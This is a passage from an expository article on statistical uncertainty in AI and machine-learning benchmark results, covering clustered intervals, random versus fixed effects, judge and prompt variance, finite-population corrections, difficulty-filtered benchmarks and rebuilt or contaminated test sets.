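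Using the unbiased variance and the multiplier from Student's t-distribution restores the coverage. The multiplier depends on the number of clusters, not the number of questions, and is 2.45 for seven clusters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a hierarchical Bayesian model that groups answers by item, items by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and estimates all the levels together. The model moves each cluster's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the cluster has little data. Luettgau and colleagues call this partial pooling and recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

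Partial pooling makes the estimates for individual clusters steadier, but it doesn't increase their number. The model also needs a prior distribution, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data. With only a few clusters, the estimated variance between them depends heavily on that assumption.

### Classes that recur across few-shot tasks

Drawing few-shot tasks without replacement keeps any image from appearing twice, but the same class can still appear in several tasks. Lafargue and colleagues reason that both the classes and the images can therefore count as independent draws from their underlying distributions. This is reasonable for the images but wrong for the classes in most of their datasets.

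The texture photographs are the clearest case, because every task uses five of the same seven textures. Across the seven tasks, which reuse no photographs, each texture appears five times on average. CLIP's open interval of 84.00 ± 4.50 therefore applies to new photographs of these seven textures, not to new textures.

A simple model shows how much is missing. Suppose the accuracy on a task is the average of the accuracies on its five textures, plus noise, and that accuracy varies between textures with a variance of σ_c². An average over seven textures then has a variance of σ_c²/7 as an estimate for all textures of this kind. The tasks can reveal this variance only where they use different textures. The average of five textures drawn from seven has a variance of

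(σ_c²/5) × (1 − 5/7) = (2/35) σ_c²,

and the usual formula divides this again by the seven tasks. It therefore includes only 2/35 of the class variance it needs, or about 6%. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points between textures, the choice of textures would contribute 3.8 points to the true standard error but only 0.9 points to the calculated one.

Omniglot is an exception because each character can appear in only one task, so the open interval reflects the choice of characters. But *Meta-Dataset* assigns whole alphabets to training or testing, and the test characters come from just 20 alphabets. An interval for characters from new alphabets would have to treat each alphabet as a cluster.

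An evaluator can estimate the class variance from existing results. The simplest way is to calculate a method's accuracy on each texture over many tasks, then divide the standard deviation of the seven averages by √7. However, the accuracy on one texture depends on the others in the task, since braided patterns are easier to recognize when no other texture looks similar. The jackknife accounts for this if the evaluator leaves out one texture at a time instead of one image. With 600 tasks, each of the seven jackknife averages comes from the roughly 171 tasks that did not use the omitted texture.

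The result tends to be too high when particular combinations of classes matter a lot. The unbiased alternative compares tasks that share no classes, but it can't be used here because two such tasks need ten classes.

None of these methods can give a precise answer from seven classes. If the seven averages had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for new textures would be 2.45 × 3.8, or ± 9.2 points, about twice the open interval. The true standard deviation between textures could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.2 times the measured one. A more precise answer requires more textures, since more photographs of the same seven would barely help. DTD has 47 textures, most of which *Meta-Dataset* reserves for training and validation. An evaluator who tests models pre-trained on other data could use all 47, which would narrow the interval to ± 2.9 points at the same standard deviation.

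### Fixed and random effects

Each question in DROP belongs to a single passage, so questions are nested in passages. In MGSM, problems and languages are crossed, because each of the 250 problems appears in all ten languages. Clustering by problem gives an interval for new problems in the same ten languages. Every cluster contains the same languages, so the interval's width does not include uncertainty from the choice of languages.

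This interval treats problems as a random effect, meaning that the problems in the study represent a larger population that the conclusion should cover. It treats languages as a fixed effect, meaning that the conclusion covers only the languages in the study. Whether an effect is treated as random or fixed changes the standard error but not the formula for the average.

Psychologists who study language have argued about this choice since Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a researcher has 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster. The researcher averages each person's reading times for each kind of word and tests the difference across people. This treats the people as a random sample and the words as fixed. If the 20 nouns happen to be unusually familiar, another 50 people will also read them faster, but the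 difference could disappear with 20 other nouns.

Researchers often run one test across people, with a statistic F₁, and another across words, with a statistic F₂. A significant result in both doesn't establish a difference for new people reading new words. Clark recommended combining them into

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 5, each is significant at the 5% level in an experiment of this size, where the threshold is a little over 4. But min F′ is only 3.1, which is not significant.

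Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, F₁ and F₂ produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that the remedy, min F′, is very conservative when words differ little or when people respond to the difference in much the same way.

R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out that treating words as fixed isn't a problem in some studies, and that in others the right analysis is debatable. The same is true of classes in image recognition. The maker of a system that reads German road signs may care only about the 43 signs in the Traffic Signs dataset, and can then treat them as fixed.

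### Why no bootstrap is exact for crossed data

Crossed factors are common in language-model evaluations. An evaluator may put every item to a model in several wordings, or have several automated judges, which are language models that grade answers, score every response. The scores then form a table with one row per item and one column per judge. A simple model for a score is

score = overall average + item effect + judge effect + remainder.

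Let the three effects have variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E². With R items and C judges, the average of the whole table has the variance

σ_A²/R + σ_B²/C + σ_E²/(RC).

Every score by a lenient judge is a little too high, so adding items does not reduce the second term.

McCullagh proved that no bootstrap can estimate this variance correctly for all such tables if it chooses what to redraw without looking at the scores. An unbiased estimate adds the variance of the item averages divided by R to the variance of the judge averages divided by C, then subtracts σ_E²/(RC) because both terms include the remainder and their sum counts it twice. In some tables, this subtraction makes the estimate negative. A bootstrap can't match a negative estimate, because it computes the variance of a set of recomputed averages, which is never negative. McCullagh thought a bootstrap that did look at the scores was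 unlikely to work either, but couldn't prove it.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied an approximate method that McCullagh had also considered. The method resamples the rows of a score table with replacement, separately resamples the columns the same way, and keeps the scores where the chosen rows and columns meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example with people responding to words. If the method draws a person twice and a word three times, that person's response to that word counts six times.

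For large tables without gaps, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a variance of about

σ_A²/R + σ_B²/C + 3σ_E²/(RC).

This bootstrap counts the remainder three times, once in the row averages, once in the column averages and once on its own. If items differ appreciably from one another, and judges do too, the remainder is small and the interval is only slightly too wide. If neither items nor judges differ at all, the estimated variance is three times too large. Owen suggests that a slightly wide interval may be preferable to a correction that could make the variance estimate negative. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, study the same approach for more than two crossed factors.

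Resampling individual scores is much worse, because it treats them as independent. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, the average rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings. A bootstrap that resamples individual ratings therefore understates the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

The table compares the methods for 500 items and five judges, assuming standard deviations of 35 points between items, 5 between judges and 20 for the remaining variation.

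| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|
| Single scores | 0.8 |
| Items, with all five scores of each | 1.6 |
| Items and judges separately (pigeonhole) | 2.6 |
| Correct value for new items and new judges | 2.8 |

The pigeonhole result is slightly too small here, although Owen calls the method conservative. Owen's formulas assume many rows and columns, but there are only five judges, so the bootstrap captures four fifths of the variance between them, by the same (b − 1)/b rule as for clusters.

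### How much judges and prompts contribute

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured these variances in real evaluations. Messing calls the approach "total evaluation error". It extends the model above to items, prompt wordings, judges and temperature settings, along with interactions between pairs of them. An item-by-judge interaction, for example, means that a judge is unusually strict about some answers and not others. Leaving out temperature, which mattered little, the average over N items, V prompt wordings and M judges has the variance

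σ_item²/N + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + σ_item×prompt²/(NV) + σ_item×judge²/(NM) + σ_prompt×judge²/(VM) + remainder/(NVM).

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three language models judged each of 141 answers that four chatbots gave to 36 prompts. The judges rated about 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mainly about the rest. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, item-by-judge interactions for 16.7%, prompt-by-judge interactions for 12.4%, and the wording of the judges' instructions by itself for less than 0.5%.

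A naive standard error reflects only how much scores vary across items. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected standard errors were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as large.

Adding items makes this problem worse. As N grows, the naive interval keeps shrinking, but the terms for prompts and judges stay the same. The few-shot interval shrinks in the same way when a program draws more tasks from the same images. Messing showed the effect of adding items with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Three judges scored each pair with five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations, but each naive interval used only one. The naive intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but it fell to 78% with 2,000.

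On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%, but this figure depends on which wordings count as legitimate. Messing excluded one that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%.

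The estimates for judges are also much less certain than those for items because they rest on only three judges, although leaving out any one judge only moved the combined share of the three judge terms from 73% to between 68% and 83%. Messing's formula divides the judges' squared deviations by three instead of two and uses the multiplier 1.96. If judges were the only source of error and their strictness were normally distributed, the resulting interval would contain the average over all possible judges only about 75% of the time. The Arena experiment couldn't reveal this shortfall because its target was the average over the same three judges. For that target, the corrected intervals are wider than necessary.

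### Judges chosen on purpose

There is a good case for treating judges as fixed. People running an evaluation choose a judge because it follows instructions well or agrees with human graders, rather than drawing one at random from all language models, and they may make it part of the benchmark's definition. AILuminate now uses a single judge that its publisher, MLCommons, trained for the purpose. The score is then the share of answers this judge rates as safe, so the strictness of other judges doesn't affect the score's uncertainty.

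Messing partly agrees, writing that researchers usually select judges "with intent" and don't want to generalize to a population of models. The proposed interval still includes variance for new judges. It is too wide for a fixed panel, with coverage of 99% to 100% in simulations. Messing notes that an interval for the fixed panel would hold the judges and prompts fixed and resample only the matches.

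Treating judges as fixed is even easier to defend in comparisons. If the same judges score two chatbots, a judge who is equally strict with both shifts both scores equally, and the effect cancels. The largest component in the AILuminate analysis, at 43.8%, would then disappear from the difference. Any tendency of a judge to favour one chatbot over another would remain, and Messing acknowledges that the current model leaves this interaction out. The published percentages therefore don't measure how uncertain a ranking of chatbots is.

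If the judge is treated as fixed, the score measures performance only as that judge rates it. A judge that is too lenient will inflate the score by the same amount in every repetition, and only a comparison with reliable labels, such as human ratings, can reveal the bias. The evaluator also has to choose the judge before seeing the results, because the interval doesn't account for the bias from trying several judges and reporting the most favourable score.

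The same choice arises for AI agents, which work through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, using results for 17 models under six harnesses. The published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Intervals that also include variation between tasks and between harnesses separate none. A company that has chosen one harness can leave out the variation between harnesses, but it still needs to include the variation between tasks because its own tasks will differ from the benchmark's.

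## Which population should the interval describe?

The interval should describe the population that the conclusion is about. It should include the data variance if the conclusion concerns a more general skill, but not if it concerns only the items in the benchmark. Some statisticians reject even the wider interval, because nobody drew the items at random.

### The benchmark as the target

A benchmark score describes a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, so anyone can check it without assuming anything about other questions. If the model's answers vary between runs, or a program assembles few-shot tasks at random, the evaluator can make the remaining uncertainty as small as they like by adding runs or tasks.

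Sometimes only the questions on the list matter. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are published, where a learner who knows every answer will pass. Another of Wang's examples is a list of open problems, where someone who needs one particular theorem gains little from a model that proves similar ones.

An interval that covers other questions is needlessly wide when only the benchmark's own questions matter. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Tailored inference for finite populations*, describe a healthcare provider that wants to know how a treatment would affect its own patients. An interval for a hypothetical infinite pool of patients includes uncertainty about who the patients are, which the provider already knows. Jin and Rothenhäusler hold the patients' known attributes fixed and obtain shorter intervals.

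The same data can therefore support a narrow claim more precisely than a broad one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses language models to rate how appropriate second-language learners' replies are. With four prompts and three models, the reliability of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.93 if the three models represent all capable models and 0.98 if the conclusion covers only these three. According to the paper, the higher figure is acceptable only for the narrower claim, and researchers should state which claim they are making.

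### The benchmark as a sample of a skill

Most people who read benchmark scores don't care about the particular items in the benchmark. A company that buys a coding model won't ask it to solve the benchmark's 500 problems again, and few-shot researchers have no special interest in 840 photographs of textures. This is why both Miller and Lafargue et al. want intervals to include the data variance.

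Binette and Reiter likewise say that a language-model benchmark aims to find out how well a model should do on similar tasks. One of their examples, Format-Following, contains 494 instructions to arrange data in a specified way, covering 248 types of format. An office that uses the model will have different data and probably different formats.

Wang shows how ignoring the choice of items can mislead evaluators. Suppose model A always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B always answers 52 correctly. B would lead every time the models were rerun on those questions. But if A gets half of all such questions right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 to the next. B's two-question lead could easily disappear or reverse on another set.

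Some papers combine both views. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats the difficulty of each question as a draw from an unknown distribution, which implies a superpopulation. It then notes that a benchmark's questions are usually fixed and analyses only the effect of generating more answers to each.

### Enumerative and analytic inference

Survey statisticians have long distinguished these aims. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called a question enumerative if it concerns a finite population that one could in principle count, such as how many households are poor this year. He called a question analytic if it concerns the process behind the figures, such as how poverty arises. Conti and Di Iorio describe enumerative inference as a static picture of one population, whereas analytic results hold for every population that the same process generates. The superpopulation is a mathematical model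 of that process.

Enumerative inference needs no model of the process if the sample is random. Jerzy Neyman, who also developed confidence intervals, argued for random sampling in the 1930s. He criticized a study that used 29 large districts to represent all of Italy. According to *The Second Controversy*, Neyman showed that a sample of many smaller communes would have been considerably more accurate. He also thought models of a population were always liable to misrepresent it. With random selection, statisticians can judge an estimator by how its results vary across all the samples the draw could have produced.

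An evaluator who draws 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions at random, perhaps to save money, is following Neyman's advice. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, give the standard error for a random sample from a finite population as

SE = √((1 − n/N) × s²/n),

where n is the number of questions in the sample, N the number in the benchmark and s the standard deviation of a single score. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. It reflects the fact that the evaluator already knows the results for part of the population.

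At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation s of the per-question scores is 0.4. For the superpopulation, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of 0.4/√100, or 4.0 percentage points. For the full 500-question benchmark, the finite-population correction multiplies this by √(1 − 100/500), which gives 3.6 points.

| Questions drawn from 500 | Standard error for the superpopulation (points) | Standard error for the full benchmark (points) |
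|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0 |

The uncertainty is zero only for a model that always gives the same answers. For other models, the score from one run through all 500 questions could change if the model were run again.

The squared standard error in the superpopulation column is always the squared standard error in the full-benchmark column plus 1.8², the variance from sampling the benchmark's 500 questions from the superpopulation. Conti and Di Iorio prove a more general version of this split. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) also use the split in *Pro-Active Inference*. Their method uses a machine-learning model to help choose which items to label next, and it gives one interval for the finite population and another for the superpopulation.

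The right column depends on the purpose of the sample. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates language models' scores from a small part of a benchmark and treats the score on the complete benchmark as the true value. An evaluator who uses a random subset for this purpose should apply the finite-population correction. It lowers the standard error by 29% when the subset contains half of the benchmark's questions, but by only 2.5% when it contains 5% of them.

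### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In the NIST report AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. The enumerative target is benchmark accuracy, and the analytic target is generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all potential items like those in the benchmark. They evaluated 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). The table gives NIST's summary of the GPQA-Diamond results.

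| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average: standard deviation of the results divided by √n | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Regression-free: averages over several runs per question | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Generalized linear mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The simple average gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation between questions. Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions, as in the earlier example and in GPQA-Diamond. Two models answer every question ten times, difficulty is evenly spread, and the models' accuracies on the questions have a correlation of 0.5. A lead must then exceed 2.5 points to be significant in benchmark accuracy and 4.8 points to be significant in generalized accuracy. A model that leads by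 four points is better on these 198 questions but may not be better on similar ones.

A generalized linear mixed model describes the chance p of a correct answer. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

where the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution. The method estimates the abilities and the spread of the difficulties together. Keller and colleagues find that, when the assumptions fit, the method gives similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods but with narrower intervals.

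The mixed model also shows details that an average hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%. Their answers to a given question were more consistent when it was about data tables than when it was about logical fallacies, but their accuracy varied more across the table questions. Adding new questions to a benchmark of such table questions would therefore help more than running the existing ones again.

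These gains depend on additional assumptions. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of them against the data, and that doing so may also reveal faults in the benchmark. But the data contain only the questions the developers chose, so a good fit doesn't show that those questions represent the ones a reader cares about.

### Items that nobody drew at random

Benchmark developers rarely have a list of all possible questions to draw from. They collect old exams, hire writers or use whatever problems they find online. Statisticians call the result a convenience sample, and some think a standard error for a wider population is meaningless for such a sample.

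Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, make this argument about research on crime. Their main example is a study of women in a shelter for victims of domestic abuse, in which the researcher wants to know what share of them would like a restraining order. They consider three ways to treat the data:

- The researcher can treat the women now in the shelter as the whole population. There is then no sampling error, and the result may help the staff plan for these residents, but it doesn't apply to anyone else.
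- The researcher can treat them as a random sample of residents of all shelters in the area over the past year. That population exists, but shelters differ in whom they admit, and admissions vary with the season and with the staff's earlier experiences.
- The researcher can treat them as a random sample of all the residents whom the same social processes could have produced. Nobody could study that population, even with unlimited money.

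Berk and Freedman consider the last option circular, because the population is defined only as whatever the data are a random sample from. They conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". The same criticism can be made of a benchmark's superpopulation of "similar questions".

They also show that standard errors can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In a simulation, a probation officer decides whether to report an offender by recalling one of the previous four cases. The chance of a new report is 50% if the officer reported that person and 10% otherwise. For 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct figure is 6.2. The correlation between successive cases is only about 0.12, so a researcher would probably not notice the problem.

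Benchmark writers may produce more questions of a kind that worked well before, so the questions may not be independent. Clustered standard errors help only if the evaluator knows which questions belong together. Berk and Freedman distrust such adjustments in general and recommend repeating the study instead.

Hirschauer and colleagues agree that p-values and standard errors are meaningless for a convenience sample unless researchers can correct for how the sample was selected. Researchers can still generalize from such data to a wider population, but on scientific grounds and without the apparent support of a p-value. For a benchmark, this would mean reporting a score of, say, 80% on its 500 questions and explaining why the result should or should not apply elsewhere.

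### Replies to the objection

Statisticians and methodologists don't all accept this conclusion. Sterba (2009) finds that psychology textbooks contradict each other. In one, Shadish, Cook and Campbell deny that any statistical logic supports formal generalization from deliberately chosen samples, while in another Cronbach allows it under certain conditions.

Hirschauer and colleagues write that a superpopulation can make sense if a fairly stable real-world process produced the data and will continue to operate for a stated period. A website that publishes new programming problems every week comes close to meeting this condition, because an evaluator can collect next month's problems. If volunteers wrote a set of questions once, for a single project, there is no obvious process that will produce more of them.

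Another reply is to model the differences between the sample and the population. A comment on the blog post *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) recommends studying how a result depends on factors such as person, scenario and time, and then extrapolating to the population of interest. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 375 short tasks in a benchmark and 50% of the 125 long ones, for an average of 80%. A company whose work is half short and half long tasks should expect

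0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%,

with a 95% interval of about ± 4.6 points. The usual interval of 80% ± 3.5 doesn't contain this value at all. However, the correction works only if task length is the only relevant difference between the benchmark and the company's work.

Evaluators can also state how far the unseen items might differ from those they have. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, develop this idea mainly for experiments, but it also applies to benchmarks. If a model is tested on 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions and gets 80 right, its score on all 500 must lie between 16% and 96%, depending on the other 400 answers. If the evaluator assumes that its accuracy on those 400 is within five points of 80%, the range shrinks to 76% to 84%. If the 100 questions were drawn at random, the evaluator can calculate how likely this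 assumption is to hold. Otherwise, they have to defend it by argument, but readers can see it and choose a different value.

The superpopulation interval is also useful as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. It shows how much a score would vary if the items were independent random draws. This assumption is usually favourable, because real items tend to resemble each other and may differ systematically from the items users care about. If a difference between two models isn't significant even under this assumption, the benchmark gives little support for a general claim that one is better. Even with a significant difference, the claim still depends on whether the items are representative.

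Berk and Freedman's objection doesn't rule out this use of the interval, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the draw took place. The "95%" is therefore the coverage under an idealized assumption, not a success rate measured on new data. Evaluators can measure that rate only by collecting new items.

### Benchmarks filtered for difficulty

The assumption that questions are drawn at random fails in a known direction when developers keep only questions that current models get wrong. They do this so that the benchmark isn't too easy at publication. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, is a well-known example.

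Suppose writers propose 1,000 questions. Two models, F and G, each have accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions of this kind, so each averages 50%. The models have the same accuracy on half of the questions and unrelated accuracies on the other half. The developers run F once on every question and keep the roughly 500 it gets wrong.

F scores 0% on these questions in the run that selected them. If the developers run it again, it will average 33%, because it failed some of them by chance. Anyone who compares the 0% with a later model's score will therefore see progress even if there was none. G averages 42%, because some questions that are hard for F are not hard for G. The table shows how these figures change if a question is included only when F fails it several times in a row.

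| Failures by F required to keep a question | Questions kept | F's average on new runs | G's average | Apparent lead of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 42% | 8 points |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 38% | 13 points |
| 5 | 17% | 14% | 32% | 18 points |

The filter therefore makes the benchmark unfair to F as a measure of general skill. With 500 questions, one new run of each model and a filter that requires only one failure, the paired 95% interval for G's lead runs from about 3 to 14 points. The interval accounts for the data variance but excludes the true difference over all the questions that writers propose, which is zero. Collecting more questions with the same filter would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

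Other models can be at a disadvantage too. A later version of F probably shares some of its weaknesses, so it would score lower than an equally good model from a different developer. If the developers use several models as filters, comparisons among those models may be reasonably fair, but comparisons between them and other models are not. A mixed model that gives each question a single difficulty doesn't solve this, because the selected questions are harder for F than for other models, and that extra difficulty would lower F's estimated ability.

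G's lead is still real on the 500 questions. It would also hold for new questions that similar writers propose and F gets wrong. A filtered benchmark has a more clearly defined population than most benchmarks, because the filter is an explicit rule that the developers can reapply. But the population depends on the exact version of F, and few readers want to know how models perform on questions that one outdated model got wrong. If F's provider withdraws it, nobody can collect new questions from that population.

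Developers can avoid the problem by also keeping a random sample of the rejected questions. Hirschauer and colleagues explain that each sampled item's weight should be one divided by its probability of selection. If the developers keep all 500 questions that F got wrong and a random 50 of the 500 that it got right, each of the 50 has a weight of 10. On new runs, F averages 33% on the questions it first got wrong and 67% on the others, while G averages 42% and 58%. With the weights, both models average 50% again.

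The standard error for either model's weighted average would be about 3.5 points, because only 50 questions represent half of the population. With 550 questions drawn at random from all the proposals, it would be 2.1 points. If the developers discard every question that F got right, no weighting can correct the comparison, because those questions had no chance of entering the benchmark.

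## Do intervals predict scores on newly collected test sets and other datasets?

An open interval predicts scores on new data only if the new data come from the same source and go through the same selection. When researchers have rebuilt benchmarks, scores have often fallen by many times the width of such an interval. Differences between models have usually changed much less, except when some models had been trained on far more of the old items than others.

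### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years researchers compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 of them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original collection process. The team took photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same period as the old ones. Paid workers, following instructions much like the original ones, then picked out the photographs that showed the right class. The team drew ten images per class, matching the old images' selection frequencies, where an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it.

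The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones. The standard error is 0.17 points for the old score and 0.45 for the new one, so scores on two random samples from the same source should differ by at most 0.9 points in 95% of cases. Other models lost similar amounts, up to 14 points. On a similarly rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, models lost 3 to 15 points.

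Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. Let A be a model's accuracy on a test set and S its accuracy over everything the source of that test set could supply. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − S_old) + (S_old − S_new) + (S_new − A_new).

The first bracket combines the old test set's sampling error with any advantage models gained because developers tuned or trained them on the old items. The middle bracket is the effect of a changed collection process, and the last is the new test set's sampling error. A confidence interval covers only the sampling errors.

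The newest models' lead over older ones grew on the new images. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 additional points on the new ones for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Exposure to the old images should have helped the newest models most, because their developers had years of results on those images to build on, and the lead would then have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues note that exposure could still have raised all the scores equally.

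The collection process had a large effect. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidate photographs, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for selecting images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the old images | 73% | −11.8 |
| Require a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

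Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's creators had already discarded images with low frequencies, but the new candidates came unfiltered from Flickr. If eight of ten workers picked both a new candidate and an old image, the new candidate is therefore more likely to be a doubtful image that scored high by chance.

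Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the matching should have made them equal. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

Some of that remainder may come from the labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the drop to photographs that show several valid classes, because the usual scoring accepts only one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the old images, which raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points for language models that can process images. For comparison, the sampling interval for 50,000 images extends less than half a point on either side of the score.

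### New arithmetic problems

Exposure is a greater concern for language models, which learn from web text that may contain the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and classified 27.7% of MMLU entries as contaminated.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked whether the new set, GSM1k, was equally hard:

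- People who had to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. With so few people, this check could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty.
- Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

The worst models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones lost little. At 80% accuracy, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 3 points between two sets of this size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. But memorization didn't account for all their ability, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

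### Telling exposure from difficulty

A lower score on new items can mean that models had seen the old ones or that the new ones are harder. Uneven drops across models don't show which explanation is right, because harder items may affect weak models more than strong ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) has this problem in its comparison of nine models on puzzles from different years. Only 56 of its puzzles came from after most of the models' training cutoffs, so the standard error of a drop was about 8 points, and only the three largest drops exceeded twice that. Three of the models had cutoffs late enough for their training data to include these puzzles too, so exposure can't explain their drops.

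One remedy is to check that the old and new items are alike. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compares bugs in an operating-system kernel from before and after the models' training cutoff. Small fixes make up 42% of the earlier group and 47% of the later one, and most parts of the kernel with earlier bugs also have later ones. The agents' patches closely matched the developers' patches more often for the earlier bugs, as would be expected if the models had been exposed to those bugs in training.

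*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models with different training cutoffs on the same questions. On forecasting questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, had an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff. Because both models answered the same questions, a difference in the questions' difficulty can't explain the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have done better because its training data covered the period or because it is the better forecaster. Testing both models on questions that neither could have seen would help to separate these explanations.

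Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both old and new items in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the software in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, rearranging and rewriting code, and rewording the problem descriptions, without changing what the programs do. Four models' scores then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the three models tested this way, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2.0. For programming problems, paraphrasing the question may therefore be a poor test of whether a model was exposed to the material in training.

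Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 problems that appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise, whereas disguising the old problems had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making problems harder to solve. But the model solved only 19 of the new problems. A proportional fall would have been four or five problems, or about 4 points, which is close to the 3.6-point standard error of a single score on this set.

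*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger drops on programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. On 89 such tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. If the two versions were unrelated samples with one run per task, these drops would be 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors. The real standard errors are probably smaller because the tasks are paired and each has several runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the changed tasks may be harder even for a programmer who has never seen the originals.

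The evidence of exposure is more direct for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On nine of 63 tasks from another benchmark, it wrote down what appeared to be hidden grading rules that neither its instructions nor its tools had supplied. Its predecessor did so on one.

New items don't always lower scores. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds no consistent fall on recent editions of two exams.

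### Differences between models

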